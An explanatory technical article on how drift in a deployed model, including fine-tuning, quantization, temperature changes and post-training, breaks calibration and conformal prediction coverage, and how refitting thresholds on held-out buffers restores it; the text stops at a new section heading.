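# Keeping uncertainty estimates valid when a deployed model's errors drift

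## What coverage and calibration promise, and how drift breaks the promise

An uncertainty estimate is a number or set that accompanies a model's prediction and indicates how likely the prediction is to be right. A diagnostic model may report an 80% probability of pneumonia. A delivery service may quote 25 to 40 minutes instead of 32. People and software act on these estimates. A hospital may send every case where the model is less than 90% confident to a radiologist, and an automated assistant may hand a question to a person when its list of plausible answers grows too long.

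Two statistical properties, calibration and coverage, make the estimates usable. Estimates are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases given an 80% probability of pneumonia turn out to be pneumonia. Coverage applies to models that output a set of candidate answers, called a prediction set, for each case. It is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer, and the miss rate is one minus coverage.

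Developers achieve coverage and calibration by comparing a model's outputs with known outcomes, also called labels, and correcting the discrepancy. The correction is based on past errors, so it stays right only while new errors resemble them. In deployment, the distribution of errors often changes over time. Any such change is called drift.

### Calibrated probabilities and expected calibration error

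*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a model f of a yes-or-no event as perfectly calibrated if P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X), where X is the input and Y the outcome. For example, the event occurs in 20% of the cases where the model outputs 0.2. A forecaster can meet this definition by giving the long-run average every time. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a forecast carries no information about which predictions are more likely to be correct.

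The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Most models output many distinct probabilities, so analysts sort predictions into bins, compute the gap in each bin and weight it by the bin's share of the predictions. Take 1,000 predictions in three bins:

| Stated probability | Predictions | Correct | Observed frequency | Gap |
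|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.06. The model is overconfident in the top bin and slightly underconfident in the bottom bin, and these errors don't cancel because the ECE uses absolute values.

The measured ECE depends on the bins. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the binned ECE never exceeds the unbinned one, and they construct a model with an ECE of one half whose two-bin value is close to zero. Sampling noise pushes the estimate up, because random gaps in different bins do not cancel. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore shows a positive ECE on real data. The average excess can reach √(K/n) for K bins and n predictions, a bound of 0.1 for ten bins and 1,000 predictions. Comparing this month's ECE with last month's therefore requires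 the same bins and the same number of predictions, and even then a small rise may be only noise.

Developers repair miscalibration by fitting a correction that maps each stated probability to a better one. Binning replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never decreases. Logistic rescaling stretches or shrinks the log-odds with one or two parameters, and temperature scaling is its simplest form. Of the three methods, logistic rescaling needs the least data but can correct the fewest kinds of error.

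### Prediction sets from split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn any model's output into prediction sets with a stated coverage. The most common form, split conformal prediction, dates back to 2002 and has four steps.

1. Train the model and choose a score, a number saying how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction, with higher meaning worse. For a numerical forecast the score can be the distance between candidate and forecast. For a classifier it can be the negative logarithm of the candidate's probability.
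2. Set aside n cases with known outcomes that played no part in training. This is the calibration set. Compute the score of the true answer in each case.
3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the target miss rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, admit to the prediction set every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

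With n = 200 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 181st smallest score.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new case is statistically like the n calibration cases, its true answer's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the scores are ranked together. Ignoring ties, it falls at or below the k-th smallest calibration score with probability k/(n+1), and the choice of k in step 3 makes this at least 1−α. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) also gives the upper limit, 1−α + 1/(n+1), so the sets are not needlessly cautious. With 200 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 181 and the probability is 181/201, or 90.05%. Using the 180th score, the plain 90th percentile, would give 89.6%, which is why the formula uses n + 1. With fewer than nine calibration cases, k exceeds n, and a 90% set must include every candidate.

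The counting relies on exchangeability, which means that every reordering of the n + 1 cases has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. If a stream's errors grow over time, the order of the cases carries information, so the cases are not exchangeable.

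The coverage guarantee doesn't require a good model. A poor model produces large prediction sets, but they still cover the true outcome at the promised rate. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee depends on exchangeable scores, not on the model being correct. Exchangeability is therefore the guarantee's only support, and the calibration scores have to represent the scores that will occur in deployment.

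The guarantee also holds only on average over cases. If three quarters of the cases are easy and the sets cover 96% of them, coverage on the hard quarter can be as low as 72% while the total is still 90%.

### How much the fitted threshold varies

The stated 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. The developer has only one, and its threshold comes out somewhat high or low. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for n independent calibration cases with continuous scores, true coverage follows a Beta distribution with mean 1−α and variance α(1−α)/(n+2). This result is exact when (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number and very nearly exact otherwise. The true miss rate therefore has a standard deviation of about √(α(1−α)/n) across calibration sets. At α = 0.1, this is 2.1 percentage points for n = 200 and 0.9 points for n = 1,000. As *Conformal Prediction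 via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) stresses, the conformal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution; the lower tail shows how often a calibration set gives coverage well below the stated level. With 200 cases, roughly one set in six leaves a true miss rate above 12%.

This error does not fade as outcomes accumulate. If the threshold came out low, the sets might keep missing 12% of cases instead of the target 10%, even without drift. A monitor that tests the misses against a target of exactly 10% will eventually signal a change that never happened. A larger calibration set reduces the problem. Fitting the threshold at a miss rate slightly below the target α, by a margin of order 1/√n, also helps, because it keeps the true miss rate at or below α with a probability the developer chooses. Both remedies require independent cases; exchangeability alone is not enough.

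### Three sources of drift

**The model changes.** A developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data) or replaces it with a new version. Every score is then different, even if the cases stay the same. A threshold fitted before the change and still used after it is called a stale threshold.

**The inputs change.** Users ask different questions, or the developer launches the service in a new country. Coverage can change even if the relation between input and outcome stays the same, because the mix of cases is different. In the example with easy and hard cases, coverage drops from 90% to 84% if the share of hard cases grows from a quarter to half.

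**The relationship between inputs and outcomes changes.** The same symptoms now point to a different disease, or the same price history precedes different market behavior. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, mention new legislation and major world events as causes in finance. In one test, they predicted daily stock volatility and included a comparison method that set its threshold from the previous 1,250 trading days, aiming for 90% coverage. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, that method's coverage fell far below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis, even though its threshold was updated as new data arrived. The paper plots four clear failures picked from twelve stocks, so the result shows that such losses occur but not how common they are.

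The sources can act together, and some simple bookkeeping helps to separate them. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, compare the old model on old data with the new model on new data by way of an intermediate step, the new model on old data:

coverage lost = (old model, old data − new model, old data) + (new model, old data − new model, new data)

Each term is a difference in coverage at the same stale threshold. The first bracketed term is model drift, which a developer can estimate on the day of an update by running the stored calibration set through the new model, with no fresh outcomes. The other term is data drift, which combines changes in the inputs with changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Measuring it requires outcomes from current cases. A developer can look for changed inputs without those outcomes, but a changed relation may show only in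 the outcomes.

Drift can also raise coverage. If the scores shrink, a stale threshold gives coverage above the target and makes the prediction sets larger than they need to be.

### A running example: scores that double

A simple case with exact answers is useful for comparing remedies. Let the scores of the true answers be independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1, so that the chance of a score above s is e^(−s). The 90% threshold q solves

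e^(−q) = 0.1, so q = ln 10 = 2.303.

At some moment the mean jumps to 2. The chance of a score above s is now e^(−s/2), and the miss rate at the stale threshold is

e^(−2.303/2) = √0.1 = 0.316.

Coverage falls from 90% to 68.4%, and misses become more than three times as frequent. To restore 90%, the threshold has to double to 4.605. For any new mean m the miss rate at the stale threshold is 0.1^(1/m), and the correct threshold is 2.303 × m:

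| New mean score | Miss rate at 2.303 | Coverage at 2.303 | Correct threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 1.151 |
| 1.0 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 2.303 |
| 1.2 | 14.7% | 85.3% | 2.763 |
| 1.5 | 21.5% | 78.5% | 3.454 |
| 2.0 | 31.6% | 68.4% | 4.605 |

At a mean of 1.2, the extra 4.7 points of misses are little more than two standard deviations of the threshold noise for 200 calibration cases, so a drift of that size is hard to tell from an unlucky calibration set. A doubling of the mean is easier to distinguish.

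For a classifier, the score in this example could be the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. A threshold of 2.303 then admits every answer with a probability of at least 10%. Exponential scores with mean 1 mean that the true answer's probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Doubling the scores squares that probability, so a true answer at 0.9 falls to 0.81 and stays in the set, while one at 0.3 falls to 0.09 and drops out. The example is easier than practice because its threshold is exact and its change is abrupt.

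### Why accuracy can stand still while coverage falls

Coverage can change even when accuracy doesn't, because coverage depends on the score of the true answer wherever it ranks, while accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first. A model can rearrange its probabilities below the top answer, or sharpen all of them, without changing any of its top answers.

Suppose a classifier gives three candidate answers the probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the third is true. The prediction is wrong, but the set contains the true answer because its score is 1.90, below the threshold of 2.303. An update then makes the model more confident by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, which gives 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. The top answer is the same and still wrong, but the true answer's score has risen to 2.98, so the set leaves it out. Over many such cases, accuracy stays constant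 while the sets miss the true answer more often.

Drift harms calibration in the same way. If the stated probability in the top bin of the 1,000 predictions above rises from 0.90 to 0.98 while the same 400 predictions remain correct, accuracy stays at 74% but the ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.10. Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that monitors that track error rates can miss this kind of overconfidence altogether.

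When Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned language models, coverage at a stale threshold fell in the most extreme case from 92% to 61%, while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting level. They took one model, Pythia-1.4B, through a sequence of six language tasks and found that changes in accuracy explained 18% of the variance in coverage changes. The largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of the scores explained 89%. Some of that 89% is built in, because coverage at a fixed threshold is itself one point on the cumulative distribution. The 18% is more informative, because it means that a team that watched only accuracy would have learned little about its coverage.

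### Detection delay and false alarms

A monitor is a rule that decides after each outcome whether to raise an alarm. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) set out the measures statisticians use to judge such rules.

Detection delay is the number of outcomes between a change and the alarm it triggers, usually averaged over the runs in which no alarm came before the change. In the running example, each outcome of delay adds 0.216 extra misses on average, so a delay of 50 outcomes adds about eleven. How long the delay lasts depends on how often outcomes arrive. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, note that 60 observations take two months at one a day and one second at sixty a second.

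Average run length is the mean number of outcomes until a false alarm when nothing has changed. A more sensitive monitor has a shorter detection delay and usually a shorter average run length.

Lifetime false-alarm probability is the chance that a monitor ever raises a false alarm. It can be high even when the average run length looks tolerable. Farran gives the example of a team that tests calibration every day at the 5% level and will almost certainly see a false alarm within the year. If the daily tests are independent, the average run length is 20 days and the lifetime false-alarm probability is 1. Stretching the average run length to ten years would make false alarms rare, but one would still come eventually. A monitor with a lifetime false-alarm probability of 5% never raises an alarm in 95% of unchanged streams, so its average run length is infinite.

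## Refitting the uncertainty estimates when the model is updated

A developer who replaces or fine-tunes a model knows when the change happens, so no monitor is needed to detect it. The remedy is to refit the threshold or the probability correction for the new model before anyone relies on its output. This requires a set of cases with known outcomes and one run of the new model on them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured the harm from skipping the refit and showed that changes much smaller than a new model also call for one.

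### What fine-tuning does to coverage

The most detailed measurements come from Shihab and colleagues, who put five language models through eight sequences of tasks. The models were Pythia (410 million and 1.4 billion parameters), Llama-3 (1 and 8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). Two sequences used standard sets of language-understanding tasks, two moved from general questions to legal or medical ones, one used exam questions of rising difficulty, one changed the topic of news articles, and one alternated legal, exam and news material. The eighth moved to writing code, which has no fixed list of candidate answers, and the main figures exclude it.

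At each step they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples of the new task with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Then they measured accuracy and coverage on 2,000 test cases per task. Each candidate's score was the negative logarithm of its probability. The coverage target was 90%, and they kept using the old thresholds. The main results are averages over three random seeds.

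By the end of the seven sequences, coverage had fallen by an average of 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by between five and six. Shihab and colleagues report an average ratio of 3.4 between the two losses, slightly less than those rounded means imply. The ratio was highest for Llama-3 8B, which lost 24.6 points of coverage and only 4.0 of accuracy. They suggest that larger models produce sharper probabilities, so a small change in the weights moves the scores further. But coverage loss did not consistently increase with model size. The smallest model, Pythia-410M, lost 20.7 points, more than Pythia-1.4B or Llama-3 1B. The two largest models differed from the others most clearly in keeping more of their accuracy.

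Ten techniques designed to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks did little to preserve coverage on the mixed sequence with Llama-3 8B. One of them, mixing 5% of the old training data into each new round, cut the accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 1.7, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points. With the other nine, coverage fell by between 22.9 and 30.2 points.

The study's most dramatic case is weaker evidence than it looks. In the MNLI task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After one round of fine-tuning on an unrelated task, judging whether film reviews are favorable, Pythia-1.4B's coverage on MNLI fell from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy changed by only two points. But its accuracy was 30% to begin with, and random guessing among three labels gets about 33%. Accuracy had almost no room to fall, so the small change doesn't show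 that the model kept a skill.

If a model can't tell the three labels apart, its coverage is roughly the average number of labels in the set divided by three, which implies that the sets shrank from about 2.6 labels to about one. A model without skill should output nearly full sets, so anyone using sets of one arbitrary label would have been misled. Still, this case doesn't show a competent classifier losing its coverage. The model was most accurate on the film reviews, at 80%, and its coverage there stayed between 89% and 91% after five of the six training steps and dropped to 75% after the other. The averages over all the models and sequences are better evidence than the MNLI result.

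A stale threshold can also produce higher coverage than intended. Coverage on a paraphrase task in the same sequence rose from 67% after one training step to 99% after the next.

### Model drift and data drift

Coverage followed the scores much more closely than it followed accuracy, and a bound from Shihab and colleagues explains why. If an update moves no score by more than η, only true answers whose scores were within η of the threshold can cross it. If the density of the scores near the threshold is also at most M, coverage can change by at most Mη.

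In the running example, the density at the threshold of 2.303 is 0.1. If an update raises every score by 0.2, coverage falls by 0.1 × (e^0.2 − 1), or 2.2 percentage points. An update would have to raise many scores by a large amount to lower coverage by 20 or 30 points.

That bound covers model drift. Data drift is bounded by the total variation distance between old and new cases, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Nobody knows that distance in practice, so the bound is more useful for understanding than for calculation. In the experiment, each task's cases came from the same source throughout, so the loss on any one task was due to model drift, which a developer can remove with outcomes already on file.

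### A held-out buffer for each task

The study's remedy is to keep a calibration set, called a buffer, for each task. Each buffer holds cases of the task with their outcomes, and the developer keeps these cases out of training. After every update, the developer runs all the buffers through the new model and refits each task's threshold to the new scores using the usual split conformal rule.

Old outcomes remain usable because the true answer to a stored question doesn't change when the model does. Once the new model is fixed, the stored cases and the next case of the same task are exchangeable again, provided the model wasn't trained on the stored cases. The rank argument behind split conformal prediction then applies as it did before the update. With 200 stored cases for each of eight tasks, refitting means scoring 1,600 cases with the new model.

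Shihab and colleagues compared this refit with cheaper ones on the mixed sequence, again with Llama-3 8B:

| What the developer does after the updates | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old thresholds | 33.1 |
| Fits one threshold on the latest task only | 12.8 |
| Fits a temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| Fits one threshold on all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
| Fits a threshold for each task, 200 cases each | 1.8 |
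| Fits a threshold for each task, 1,000 fresh cases each | 1.1 |

A threshold fitted only on the latest task will suit the other tasks only by chance. Temperature scaling adjusts the sharpness of the probabilities with one number, chosen to make the true answers as likely as possible on average, which doesn't ensure that the 90th percentile of the scores is in the right place. Refitting the thresholds doesn't change the model's answers, so it can't recover the eight points of accuracy that the model lost on this sequence.

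The refit with 200 cases per task cut the average loss across all seven sequences from 20.6 points to about 1.5. On the mixed sequence, the remaining loss fell as the buffer grew, from 4.8 points with 50 cases per task to 2.9 with 100, 1.8 with 200, 0.9 with 500 and 0.6 with 1,000.

These remainders make sense if they measure the distance from the target in either direction. They would be odd as average shortfalls, because the conformal guarantee puts average coverage at 90% or more for a buffer of any size. If they are distances, sampling noise in the threshold alone would produce averages of about 3.3 points for 50 cases, 1.7 for 200 and 0.8 for 1,000, close to the reported values. On this reading, the refit removed essentially all of the model drift.

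### Why a pooled threshold can be wrong for every task

Pooling the buffers is tempting, since it needs only one threshold and no record of which task a request belongs to. It gives the right coverage on average and can be wrong for each task. The proof is short. Let F_A(q) and F_B(q) be the coverage of tasks A and B at threshold q, and let w be A's share of the pooled buffer. With a large buffer, the pooled threshold solves

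w F_A(q) + (1−w) F_B(q) = 1−α.

A weighted average of two unequal numbers lies strictly between them, so unless the two tasks have equal coverage at q, one gets more than 1−α and the other less.

If tasks A and B are the same size and have exponentially distributed scores with means 1 and 2, the pooled threshold q solves ½e^(−q) + ½e^(−q/2) = 0.1. Substituting u = e^(−q/2) gives u² + u = 0.2, so u ≈ 0.171 and q ≈ 3.534.

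| Threshold | Miss rate, task A | Miss rate, task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled: 3.534 | 2.9% | 17.1% | 10.0% |
| Fitted on A: 2.303 | 10.0% | 31.6% | 20.8% |
| Fitted on B: 4.605 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| Each task its own | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The pooled threshold meets the 10% target exactly on average, but it misses one in six cases of task B. The average stays at 10% only while requests arrive in the same proportions as in the buffer. If B grows to 80% of the traffic, the overall miss rate rises to 14.2%, even though neither the model nor either task has changed.

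Shihab and colleagues prove that a task's shortfall under a pooled threshold is at most the total variation distance between that task and the pool, although their text describes the shortfall as exactly that distance. For the scores in this example, the bound is 12.5 points, and task B falls short by 7.1.

Separate thresholds become erratic when a task has few cases. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets the threshold for each group of survey respondents to a weighted average of the group's own value and the pooled one, and the same method can be applied to tasks. The group's own value gets nearly all the weight when the group is large and almost none when it is small. The averaged threshold keeps some of the pooled threshold's bias. With equal weights, task B's threshold would be 4.070 and its miss rate 13.1%.

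Using a separate threshold for each task also requires the serving software to identify each request's task. When it can't, the developer can apply the largest threshold to every request. In the example, this is 4.605, which keeps coverage at 90% for B and gives 99% for A, with larger sets than A needs.

### Changes of precision and temperature

Scores can change even when nobody retrains the model. Operators often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. They may also change the temperature, the number by which the software divides the model's raw outputs before turning them into probabilities. For a one-token answer, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. This sharpening can push the true answer out of a prediction set without changing the top answer.

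Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested what happens when the threshold comes from one such setting and the model runs in another. They used eight models with up to 7 billion parameters and twelve settings, combining three levels of precision (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. Their calibration sets held between 2,500 and 8,000 cases, so threshold noise played little part. With the deployed model at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5 and a 90% target, average coverage over the eight models was as follows:

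| Benchmark | Threshold from the same setting | From another setting, mean | From the worst other setting | From all settings pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 68.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 81.8% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting encyclopedia entries) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 86.7% |

On a fourth benchmark, choosing actions on a phone, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. On DBpedia-14, coverage differed between models much more than the average suggests. With thresholds from other settings, one model's mean coverage was 79.5%, so its sets missed the correct answer too often, while another's was 94.6%, so its sets were larger than necessary.

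The heavy losses probably occur because a high temperature flattens the probabilities. Even when the model favors a wrong answer, the true one keeps a fair share of the probability, so the fitted threshold excludes only answers with less than that share. At temperature 0.5, the true answer's probability in difficult cases shrinks toward zero, and the true answer drops out of the set. Pooling fails here for the same reason it fails across tasks, which is that a threshold that suits the average of twelve settings may not suit the one with the most concentrated probabilities.

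The experiment is more informative about temperature than about precision. On MMLU-Pro, mean coverage under mismatch rose only from 63.9% to 64.8% when Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the deployed model's temperature at 0.5 and averaged over all three of its precisions. It was 84.2% when they kept the deployed model at 4-bit precision and averaged over the four temperatures. They conclude that either kind of change is enough to cause mismatch. But they fixed a setting only for the deployed model in both comparisons, while the calibration temperature and precision both varied, so it remains unclear how a change in precision alone affects coverage.

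An operator who controls the settings can fit a threshold for each one and use the matching threshold when serving. If users or other software choose the setting without the operator's knowledge, the operator can use the largest of the twelve thresholds, which is high enough for every setting. In the tests, this restored coverage in nearly all combinations of model and benchmark, but it produced larger sets. The tests also included a method that guesses the setting from the model's output and uses the largest threshold among the plausible settings. This method has to reserve part of the permitted 10% of misses for wrong guesses about the setting, and it can produce even larger sets.

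### What post-training does to calibration

The biggest update for most language models is post-training, which turns a base model trained only to predict text into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that base models' next-token probabilities are well calibrated and that post-training significantly degrades this calibration.

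Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended this from tokens to whole answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on four sets of questions, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including the small ones, but the post-trained versions were often overconfident.

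Their explanation is based on the training objective. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to its top answer in a class of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from that answer would lower the cross-entropy loss, the penalty used in ordinary text training. Training should find such a simple correction, as long as the model's spread of answers is easy to predict from the question. Training on rewards or human preferences has no such penalty. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the one with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) were better calibrated than the version that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favor preferred responses over rejected ones.

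The explanation also predicts poor calibration when a model reasons at length before answering, because its final answer is then hard to predict from the question alone. Base models did become underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned first. Turning reasoning on or off therefore calls for a refit, as changing the temperature does.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions. The post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a confidence of 95% or more. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether accuracy rose or fell, so the exact multiples deserve little weight, but these confident errors increased in all five pairs.

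The authors also followed one version of Llama-3.1-8B through its training stages. The last stage was reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The final column divides the confident errors by all the confident answers:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% (63 answers) | 4% |
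| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% (258) | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% (621) | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% (852) | 13% |

The number of confident errors grew almost fourteenfold, largely because the model became confident far more often. The error rate among confident answers roughly tripled, which is still a serious calibration failure. Answers with at least 95% confidence should be wrong at most 5% of the time, and only the base model met that standard.

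Supervised fine-tuning can improve calibration, even though it doubled the error rate in this table. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started from Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and trained it further on seven tasks, using the same data for each of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning cut the expected calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while further reinforcement learning cut it to 0.135 and DPO to 0.117. According to the abstract, the last two methods degrade the reliability of confidence, but both slightly improved it by this measure, which they attribute to higher accuracy.

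The results probably differ because the teams tested different things. Xie, Liu and Yao measured calibration on the seven tasks they trained on. The Llama questions weren't specifically related to the fine-tuning data, and in the sequential experiments coverage collapsed mainly on tasks other than the latest one. Training with a cross-entropy loss pushes a model toward calibration on the kind of data it sees in training but doesn't ensure calibration on other data. A developer who fine-tunes a model for one group of users can therefore expect the largest errors for everyone else.

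The way software presents text to a model can also affect the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues gave a post-trained Mistral 7B the same questions with and without its chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is. It made 1,630 confident errors with the template and 864 without, while the base model made 63. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as the user's.

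A refit restores coverage after any of these changes, but it can't restore the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. One standard measure of that ability is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For a confidence measure based on repeated sampling, Huang and colleagues found that this chance fell from 78% in base models to 51% after instruction tuning. When it is that close to 50%, the refitted sets will be very large.

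### What should trigger a refit

Anything that alters the score of a true answer counts as a model change for this purpose. This includes new weights or fine-tuned add-ons, and changes to the precision, temperature, prompt, chat template, use of reasoning, or score formula. A vendor may make some of these changes without notice, and then only monitoring can reveal them.

The list of candidate answers also belongs in the inventory. In *Coverage Hides Churn*, Sharma and Tapadiya (2026) studied image classifiers that gain new labels from a text description, without retraining. The usual scores compare each label with an average over all labels, so adding labels changes the scores of the old ones. In eleven test settings, the researchers doubled the number of labels and refitted the thresholds. The refit kept the coverage guarantee, but at least one old label entered or left the prediction set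 on 53% to 90% of new images.

These percentages are high partly because each image has many old labels, any of which can change. But the changes matter if other software acts on a particular label. A shop that sends images for review whenever "damaged packaging" appears in the set can stop reviewing some of those images after it adds unrelated product categories. Sharma and Tapadiya propose scoring each label against the list that existed when the shop added it. Old decisions then stay fixed and each label keeps its coverage guarantee, but the sets are larger than after a full refit.

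### Refitting before traffic moves

The order of the steps matters, because the guarantee assumes a score that was fixed before calibration. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, a study of email filtering, give the sequence as train, validate, freeze the scorer, calibrate on separate data, and deploy. For a system with several tasks, a release can go like this:

1. Freeze the weights and every setting that affects the score.
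2. Run each task's buffer through the frozen system, with the precision, temperature and prompt that users will get.
3. Fit the threshold for each task. If the score depends on corrected probabilities, fit the correction first, on other cases.
4. Test coverage on cases that no earlier step has used.
5. Release the model and its thresholds as one package, and move traffic to it.

During a gradual rollout, two versions of the model answer requests at the same time, and each needs its own thresholds. Keeping the old model and its thresholds unchanged lets the developer go back to them without another refit.

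The size of the buffer depends on how far a single threshold's coverage may fall from the target. With a 90% target and 200 cases per task, coverage has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. Keeping it within two points of the target 95% of the time takes about 860 cases per task, and keeping it within one point takes about 3,500. Shihab and colleagues give a bound that holds for any score distribution, but it is too loose for planning. With 200 cases, it allows an error of 9.6 points at the same confidence.

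Fitting the threshold for the same frozen model on two different sets of cases almost never gives the same value, as *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out. This is a problem when a regulator repeats a vendor's calibration or two hospitals check one model before using it together. The paper proposes rounding the threshold up to the next point on a grid that both parties generate from a shared random seed. With enough cases, both usually get the same value. Rounding up can only enlarge the prediction sets, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

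### The acceptance test

An acceptance test has to distinguish a faulty release from chance variation in the buffer. Suppose a task has a buffer of 200 cases and the developer tests the new threshold on 1,000 other cases. The buffer contributes a standard deviation of 2.1 points and the test contributes about 0.9, for a combined standard deviation of 2.3.

A correct procedure will then give measured coverage as low as 87% about one time in ten, so that result is not a sign of a fault. It is still good evidence that this particular threshold covers fewer than 90% of cases, and the developer should enlarge the buffer, refit, and test again on new cases. Measured coverage of 80% is more than four standard deviations below the target and points to an error, such as a buffer scored with the wrong prompt. With eight tasks, there is about a 17% chance that at least one falls more than two standard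 deviations short by chance alone, so the developer should run a second test before canceling the release over a single poor result.

The acceptance test should compare the average set size with that of the old version as well as checking coverage, because a useless model can pass on coverage alone by producing very large sets. It should also count the old decisions that changed. In five of the experiments by Sharma and Tapadiya, coverage of the old labels moved by at most one point, while decisions changed on 60% to 67% of images.

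The number of distinct scores the updated model produces also matters. Language models asked to state their confidence as a number tend to reuse a few round ones. When Bista and colleagues asked two models for the probability that an email was phishing, Claude Sonnet 4 returned 11 different values and GPT-4o returned 10. With so few values, a threshold can only be adjusted in large steps. The target was to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. With GPT-4o, the conformal threshold flagged 0.1% of them and caught only 56% of the malicious ones, while an ordinary threshold caught 89% but flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails. Averaging three randomized answers per email gave 105 distinct values, and the conformal threshold then caught 73% of malicious emails while flagging 0.5% of legitimate ones. An update that makes the stated confidences coarser can therefore make a filter catch far fewer malicious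 emails, even though its error guarantee still holds.

### How buffers leak and go stale

If cases from the buffer are used in training, the model fits them unusually well, so their scores fall and the new threshold is too low. This can happen when engineers fine-tune the model on its past mistakes and some of those mistakes come from the buffer. Choosing among candidate models by their results on the buffer has a similar but smaller effect.

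If a fraction ε of a large buffer has leaked, the worst case is that all the leaked cases score below the threshold. The buffer cases above the threshold, a fraction α of the total, are then all clean, so the miss rate on new cases is α/(1−ε). For α = 10%, the miss rate rises to 11.1% if a tenth of the buffer has leaked and to 20% if half has. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models* (2025) derives a bound for the same problem and also concludes that split conformal prediction tolerates a small leak.

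Near-copies can leak training data into the buffer, just as exact copies can. Bista and colleagues removed emails with identical text from their collection, then compared the texts again after removing trivial differences, and found 16 more duplicates to remove from the training and validation data. A developer can run the same comparison between the buffer and the training data before each update. Published test questions are a poor buffer for models trained on much of the public internet, because nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can rule out that it has seen them.

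Some buffers are unrepresentative from the start. Bista and colleagues point out that confirmed-legitimate emails aren't a random sample of legitimate ones, because they come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews and customers' confirmations, each of which over-represents certain kinds of email. They suggest sampling so that the buffer has the same mix of features as the traffic.

Even a representative buffer becomes outdated, because a refit corrects for model drift but not for data drift. Suppose the buffer's scores under the new model have mean 1 and the refit correctly sets the threshold at 2.303. If users' questions have become harder since the developer collected the buffer, raising their mean score to 1.2, the system misses 14.7% of them from the first day. The acceptance test will detect this if its cases come from recent weeks, but not if they are as old as the buffer's. Replacing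 the oldest part of the buffer with recent outcomes before each release reduces this mismatch.

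## Rolling recalibration

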